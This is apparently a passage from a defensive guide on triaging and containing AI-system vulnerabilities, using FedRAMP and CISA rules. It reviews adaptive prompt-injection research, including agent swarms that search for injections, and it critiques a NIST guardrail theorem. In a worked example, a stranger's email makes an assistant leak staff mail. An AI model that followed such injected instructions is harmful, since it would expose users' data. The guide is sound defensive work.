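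In August, OpenAI had set targets for those earlier stages. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. These targets allow an hour before the halt order, and the 35 seconds are about 1% of the total. A company that wants faster containment should therefore usually work first on detection and on who has authority to decide. OpenAI estimates that detection requires an extra 20% on top of the computing it monitors.

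Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI has separate ways to take down its public products. Halting a model also cannot recall an email it has already sent, so limits on its tools are still needed.

### Whether anyone expects a complete solution

The NCSC and OpenAI both doubt that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. David C thinks developers may never be able to mitigate it totally, as they can SQL injection, because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and so has no equivalent of the separation that protects a database. He thinks developers should instead reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

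OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But it expects repeated rounds of attack and retraining to make attacks harder and more expensive. OpenAI has a commercial interest in people trusting its agents, so its doubt about a full solution is more persuasive than its forecast of improvement.

### What the NIST paper proves

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), had appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May, and its theorem is narrower than the claim NIST announced.

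Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker, *C*. It receives a statement, *T*, and a proposed proof, *p*, and returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* is a proof it can verify. The main theorem is:

*for any checker C, there is a true statement T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p*

In other words, every checker has some truth that it can never confirm. The result adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, in a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The unconfirmable statement in the proof is "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a prompt that the policy forbids. The argument has four steps:

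1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless words. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of some forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. A search program could then try every forbidden prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepted a pair, and output that prompt.
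3. The search program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is a million, that is only 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
4. A program shorter than *n* bits has now output a prompt that only longer programs can output. This is impossible, so the checker can never confirm the statement.

The theorem therefore concerns what a checker can prove about the length of programs. The proof uses only prompts that the policy already blocks, and no step produces a prompt that gets past it. The proof therefore does not establish Vassilev's inference that some prompts will evade any policy. For example, the theorem would also apply to a guardrail that refused every prompt, which would let nothing through.

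A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. It uses the same statement and adds a case in which short programs can output every forbidden prompt. In that case the statement is false, so a checker is not wrong when it fails to confirm it.

Neither theorem gives a success rate or an estimate of how long an attacker would have to search, so a company cannot use them to rank a flaw or set a deadline. NIST's practical advice, which is sound even without the theorems, is to keep looking for new attacks, update the guardrails when new attacks turn up, and limit the damage so that recovery is quick. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. Experiments provide better evidence of how far current defences are from that goal.

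### How defences hold up when attackers adapt

Many published tests use a fixed list of attacks. A real attacker can see what fails and try something else, and results are usually much worse when the attacker can adapt this way.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) used automated search and human testers to tune attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack with the best adaptive one against several defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

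Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind had teams of AI agents search for prompt injections together, sharing notes and their best attempts (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). The researchers built 100 scenarios in which a model was using tools for one task, such as booking a tutor, and the injected text tried to make it use an unrelated tool, such as a health tracker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) covers Progent, a defence that applies a permission policy to the agent's tools from outside the model.

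| Defence | Attack success in the easier test | Attack success in the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 published defences | Near zero for most (original tests) | Above 90% for most (adaptive) |
| Several defences on Qwen3-4B, on average | 21.7% (fixed) | 41.8% (adaptive) |
| The most robust model in the DeepMind test | 13% (150 queries) | 34% (full budget) |
| Progent | 4.2% (fixed), against 25.8% with no defence | No higher (one adaptive attack) |

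The DeepMind figures are the share of scenarios in which the agents found at least one injection that worked, so 34% is not the chance that a single hostile email succeeds. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the safeguards that Google places around its Gemini models. They chose harmless goals, so a model that recognises danger might resist a real attack better. They reply that an attacker can build a harmful action from harmless steps. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware.

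The same paper shows that a fixed test can make a model look safer than it is. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models give way to fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public competition between human testers. But every model in the DeepMind test became less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack, so a defence can weaken as attacking models improve, even if nobody changes it.

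Progent's result is encouraging but comes from a single handwritten adaptive attack and three runs. Such defences should last longer, because persuasive wording does not change a fixed permission rule. Progent can also use a model to update its rules, which gives attackers another target. In its developers' tests, attacks on that model succeeded only about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked was a filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test favoured the filter because the secrets were planted in advance, so the filter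 could search for them.

Controls outside the model can have conventional flaws. In 2025, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker remote control of the computer the agent was using. A team that ranks conventional and model-level flaws in separate lists could easily miss such a combination.

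### Checking a mitigation when results vary

To check a mitigation, a team has to repeat the attack and count the successes. Suppose the company restricts the assistant, sends it 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. If the trials are independent, the highest success rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that leaves a 5% chance of *n* failures in a row:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

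Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3/n*

After 300 clean trials, the attack's true success rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of at least one success.

A few successes do not make the test useless, but they raise the limit:

| Successes | Upper limit | With 300 trials | With 3,000 trials |
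|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2.1% | 0.21% |

The team can also use its threat model to decide how many trials to run. To check that the attacker's overall chance of success is below 10%, it needs roughly 30 trials with no successful attack for every attempt it expects. If an attacker can send 1,000 emails, the team needs 30,000 such trials, which is feasible by machine but not by hand. It may be cheaper to reduce the number of attempts, for example by letting the assistant read mail only from known senders.

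All of this assumes that the trials resemble future attacks. If a tester sends one email 300 times, the limit of 1% applies to that email alone. If the tester sends 300 different emails from an old list, the limit applies only to attacks like those on the list. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first, and no single value of *p* describes them all. The 15,000 attacks on the output filter would give a limit of 0.02% under the 3/*n* rule, but they came from one attacking system that kept revising its methods. They are good evidence that this system could not beat the filter, but weaker evidence that a different attacking system would also fail.

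A team should therefore run two tests. The first repeats a fixed set of known attacks to check whether the mitigation works as intended and whether a later change has broken it. The second gives an adaptive attacker, human or automated, a fixed number of queries or hours. The result should include that limit, as in "no success in 5,000 queries", because the attacker might have succeeded with more. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a run of failed tool calls in a live system's logs may be an early warning.

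The team should retest after every model update, because earlier trials were run on the old weights, and after any change to the system prompt or addition of a tool. Results published by others may be hard to repeat on a new model because, as Kurakin and colleagues point out, most researchers withhold their attack code or attacking models for fear of misuse. A company that relies on a hosted model should ask its supplier for notice of updates and, where possible, stay on a fixed version until the retest is complete. It should also repeat the adaptive test from time to time even if its own system has not changed, because stronger attacking models reduce the system's resistance.

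### Recording an accepted vulnerability

Some risk remains after containment and testing, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. FedRAMP's 192-day rule is a useful model because it prevents a provider from leaving a flaw "in progress" indefinitely. A team knows from the start that it cannot remove prompt injection, so it can record its decision on the remaining risk as soon as it has contained the flaw.

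FedRAMP requires eight pieces of information about each accepted vulnerability:

1. a tracking identifier
2. when and how the provider detected it
3. when the provider finished evaluating it
4. whether it is internet-reachable
5. whether it is likely to be exploitable
6. its current impact rating
7. why the provider has accepted it
8. anything else that would help customers assess or reduce the risk.

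The list has no named owner, no limits on use and no review date. FedRAMP suggests that agencies look at accepted vulnerabilities again when their own use of the service changes, but a flaw in a model can become more dangerous while a customer's use stays the same. A company should therefore add all three. For the assistant's prompt injection, the main entries might be:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
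| Owner | The head of operations, who can order the assistant offline |
| Reason | No known method removes the flaw, and the assistant saves staff about 40 hours a week |
| Limits on use | No outgoing mail to outside addresses; no access to salary files |
| Evidence | No success in 3,000 repeated trials or in 5,000 adaptive queries, with the model version and date |
| Review date | 17 June 2027, or earlier if the model, its tools or the known attacks change |

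The record's owner should be accountable for the harm and have the authority to stop the system. If an engineer owns the record but only a director can switch the assistant off, the company may lose hours in an emergency, as OpenAI did when its staff were unsure whether to stop a run.

The reason for accepting the risk should include what the company gains, because "no patch available" alone would justify keeping any system, however dangerous. The limits on use matter most, since the decision to accept the risk depends on them. If a manager later asks to let the assistant email customers, the record shows that this would remove a condition for accepting the risk, so the owner has to decide again.

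The review date in the example is 192 days after an evaluation on 7 December 2026. That interval is a reasonable maximum for a company that has no better figure, although FedRAMP does not set 192 days as a review interval. A team whose supplier updates the model every month will need to review the record much more often.

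## A worked schedule for one AI assistant

The company, findings and estimates in this example are invented. A firm of 600 people runs an assistant that reads staff email, searches internal documents and sends messages. The assistant uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the firm's own servers. Staff use it from their phones, so the server that answers them is open to the internet, but the search service behind it is not. The threat model covers contractors with a login and criminals who want money, but not governments.

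This company follows BOD 26-04 and FedRAMP as a policy, although neither binds it. CISA (2026) recommends the directive's approach to any organisation that wants better security. The company uses FedRAMP's Class C limits and reads "agency" in the rules as "department". On Monday 7 December 2026 it finishes evaluating six findings, and CISA adds the first of them to the KEV catalogue the same morning.

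### The six findings

| Finding | Threat-model facts | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS | BOD 26-04 | FedRAMP, Class C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving flaw | Any outsider can take over the server, and attackers are doing this elsewhere | 9.3 | 9.7 | 3 days and triage | N5: 2 days, and removal by CISA's date |
| Library flaw | Only a monthly reporting job loads the library, and it reads only files the company makes | 9.3 | 9.5 | 60 days | N3, not likely exploitable: 128 days |
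| Mail leak | A stranger's email makes the assistant send staff mail outside, with no click | 8.7 | 9.4 | None (3 days) | N5: 2 days |
| False document | A contractor has put a wrong bank account for a supplier into the search index | 7.1 | 8.7 | None (next upgrade) | N4 for now: 8 days |
| Broad token | The search service's access token opens every mailbox and file | 7.1 | 8.6 | None (next upgrade) | N5: 2 days |
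| Offensive text | An employee can get the model to write abuse that only that employee sees | 5.3 | 7.8 | None (60 days) | N1: routine work |

The last four findings have no CVE, so BOD 26-04 sets no deadline for them. The brackets show what CERT/CC's table would give if the company answered the four questions itself and judged each finding on its own.

The AIVSS scores use the stricter set of agent factors from the EchoLeak example, which add up to 5.5, and give no credit for mitigation. The score of 5.3 for offensive text depends on the company's decision to count the model's behaviour as part of "integrity".

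| Finding | First containment | Lasting fix | Test that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving flaw | Cut the server off from the internet but leave it switched on | Save the evidence in memory, then patch and restart | Every copy runs the patched version, and triage finds no intruder |
| Library flaw | Keep outside files away from the reporting job | Upgrade the library | The job loads the new version and produces the same report |
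| Mail leak | Block messages and web requests to outside addresses | Have a separate model with no tools read outside mail | Every outbound route refuses, and an adaptive attacker gets nothing out in 5,000 queries |
| False document | Delete it from the index and warn the finance department | Let only finance staff edit supplier records | A contractor's account can no longer add or change a supplier record |
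| Broad token | Revoke it and pause searches | Issue one limited to what the employee asking may see | The new token fails on payroll and on a colleague's mailbox, and the old one no longer works |
| Offensive text | None | Compare versions when the company next changes model | 300 known prompts on each version, with both success rates on record |

Passing the test for the mail leak closes only the containment work. The model will still follow some hostile instructions, so the company also records the leak as an accepted vulnerability. The company hosts the model itself, so no supplier can change the weights without its knowledge, and test results remain valid for longer. However, the company also has to install any improved version itself.

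Flaws in serving software are often less urgent than this one. CVE-2025-62372 is a real flaw in vLLM, a program for serving language models. GCVE (2025) shows CISA's answers for it: no known exploitation, not automatable, partial impact. On the company's internet-facing server, it would have a 60-day deadline. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* recommends restricting network access to mitigate another vLLM flaw, which lets a remote attacker make the service unavailable.

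### Ordering findings scored on different scales

CVSS and AIVSS both rank the library flaw, which no attacker can reach, above a leak that any stranger can cause. CVSS ties the flaw for first place, and AIVSS puts it second. Because all six findings are in one agent, AIVSS only breaks the ties in the CVSS ranking. Microsoft's AI table gives a severity only to the mail leak, which it rates critical. FedRAMP's N-ratings cover all six findings but give three of them the same rating, N5.

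Because no reliable formula converts a 9.4, a "critical" and an N5 into one another, the company estimates the expected loss from a week's delay in fixing each finding. It multiplies the chance of harm in that week by the resulting loss, including harm to employees whose mail leaks. The token has no row because it mainly affects how large the loss from the mail leak would be.

| Finding | Chance of harm in a week | Loss | Expected loss per week of delay |
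|---|---|---|---|
| Serving flaw | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Mail leak, with the broad token | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 |
| False document | 10% | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Offensive text | 20% | $1,000 | $200 |
| Library flaw | 0.01% | $300,000 | $30 |

The 5% for the mail leak comes from test results and the threat model. In testing, the hostile email worked 2% of the time. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will try the attack in a given week, and that an attacker would send about 35 emails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or 51%. Multiplying this by the 10% chance of an attack gives about 5%.

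These are rough guesses, so only large differences between them matter. The top two differ by only a factor of two, so the company ranks neither above the other and starts containing both on Monday morning. The library flaw would tie with the false document only if the company had underestimated the flaw's expected loss by a factor of a thousand. That could happen if the threat model is wrong about who can reach the library, so an engineer should check where the job's files come from before deferring the upgrade.

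The flaw stays on the list because the reporting job loads the library. If the library were installed but never loaded, the company could drop the finding, since FedRAMP (2026) defines vulnerable code that isn't loaded or running as a false positive.

### The mail leak and the token

The token is a more serious problem when combined with the mail leak, which gives an attacker a way to use it. Judged alone, it would be left until the next upgrade under the directive's table. The new token reduces what one hostile email could expose from all 600 mailboxes to only that of the employee using the assistant at the time.

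FedRAMP recommends that providers consider how a vulnerability interacts with others they have already found, including mitigated ones. The company therefore links the two entries and gives both N5. The work on each stays the same, but the token now has a limit of two days.

Blocking outside addresses makes a leak less likely, and narrowing the token limits the harm if one happens. The company needs both because it may have missed an outbound route, such as an image in a reply that loads from an attacker's website. By Wednesday it has made both changes and checked every route it knows of, so it lowers the mail leak's rating to N2. It then has 48 days, until 26 January 2027, to reduce the risk further. If the adaptive test later in the week finds a route that the block missed, the company has to raise the rating again and treat the flaw as overdue.

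### The false document

FedRAMP's definitions measure harm by how long an outage lasts or how much data an attack affects. One wrong account number is an "extremely limited amount" of data, which suggests N2 and a limit of 128 days. But a single payment to that account could cost the company $300,000.

The same definitions also require a provider to treat an unknown effect as debilitating until it has evidence otherwise, which gives a more sensible result. On Monday nobody knows who has seen the number or whether anyone has paid, so the company rates the document N4, for a debilitating effect on one department. Because the document came from inside the network, the limit is eight days, ending on 15 December.

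By Tuesday the engineers know that two employees asked about the supplier and that neither paid. The company could now lower the rating to N2 and wait until April. It keeps the December date because a contractor did this deliberately and could do it again. As far as the company knows, the false document is the only one of the six that anyone has used against it, yet its fix would wait until the next upgrade under the directive's table.

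### Two engineers for one week

The company has two engineers for the week, or 80 hours of work.

| Work | Hours | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Serving flaw: isolate, save evidence, patch, look for intruders, report | 24 | Monday to Wednesday |
| Mail leak: block outside addresses and check each route | 4 | Monday |
| False document: delete it and find out who saw it | 6 | Monday and Tuesday |
| Broad token: replace it | 6 | Tuesday |
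| Mail leak: fixed and adaptive tests | 16 | Wednesday and Thursday |
| Supplier records: restrict editing | 14 | Thursday and Friday |
| Reserve | 10 | Thursday and Friday |

One engineer works on the serving flaw until Wednesday evening while the other contains everything else. Cutting the server off from the internet doesn't extend this flaw's deadline. After copying the server's memory, the first engineer patches the flaw on Tuesday morning, within the 24 hours that Inside Privacy gives for this step in CISA's recommended timetable. Until then, staff can use the assistant only from the office.

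The hardest decision about capacity is how to use 14 hours on Thursday and Friday. The company could spend them either upgrading the library or restricting the supplier records. Upgrading the library would let the security team report that it had closed a flaw with a score of 9.3. The company restricts the supplier records instead, because delaying that fix another week has a much higher expected loss.

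It defers 140 hours of work:

| Deferred work | Hours | New date | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model to read outside mail | 120 | 11 to 20 January | 26 January |
| Library upgrade | 14 | 21 January | 5 February, from BOD 26-04 |
| Comparison of offensive text | 6 | Next change of model | None |

Both engineers would need nearly two more weeks for this work, so the plan is realistic only if few urgent findings arrive in January. If another serving flaw is added to the KEV catalogue that month, the redesign will probably miss its date, and the company will have to report it as overdue or keep outside messages blocked for longer.

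The reserve is for whatever triage finds. If an intruder has been on the server, ten hours won't be enough. The supplier records would then have to wait, and the company would probably need outside help. With only one engineer, the first four rows of the schedule would take up the whole week and nobody would test the block.

### Signs that a programme is failing

A reviewer can learn more from the list of findings than from the written policy. FedRAMP requires providers to treat failures in their own detection and response as vulnerabilities, so any of the problems below could be added to that list.

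One warning sign is a list in which every finding has a CVE. If the company in this example recorded only CVEs, four of its six findings would be missing from the list, including the mail leak. For an assistant that reads email from strangers, such a list usually means nobody has tested the assistant or the results are recorded somewhere else. The reviewer should ask for the latest test report and check that several of its findings appear on the list. A separate register for AI findings is acceptable if the same person sets priorities across both and somebody can show a single combined ranking.

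Teams can also meet deadlines by lowering a flaw's severity rating, so the reviewer should compare the date of each reduction with the deadline and with changes to the system. FedRAMP makes this easier for certified services, because providers must report past and current ratings and the time of each reduction. Since 5 October 2026 the scale has also included N0, for flaws that are extremely unlikely to affect anyone, which gives the reviewer one more rating to check. In the company's own record, the mail leak fell from N5 to N2 on the last day of its limit. The timing looks suspicious, but the reviewer can see the new token and the blocked addresses, and can try to send a message through the block. The reviewer should look much harder at a last-day reduction supported only by a new opinion.

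Closing a model-level flaw after one trial is another bad sign. The hostile email in this example works 2% of the time, so a single retest would find no problem 98% of the time even if nobody had changed anything. A closed entry should give the number of trials, the success rate before and after the fix, and the model version. For the serving flaw, one version check on each machine is enough, so the reviewer should check the kind of flaw before objecting to a short test.

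Finally, the reviewer should look for accepted vulnerabilities with no review date, which FedRAMP's rules allow, and for review dates that have passed without a new test or decision. These checks are particularly important for a model the company hosts itself, because no supplier's update will prompt a retest. The mail leak's record should therefore name the person who will repeat the adaptive test, and that person should know the date.
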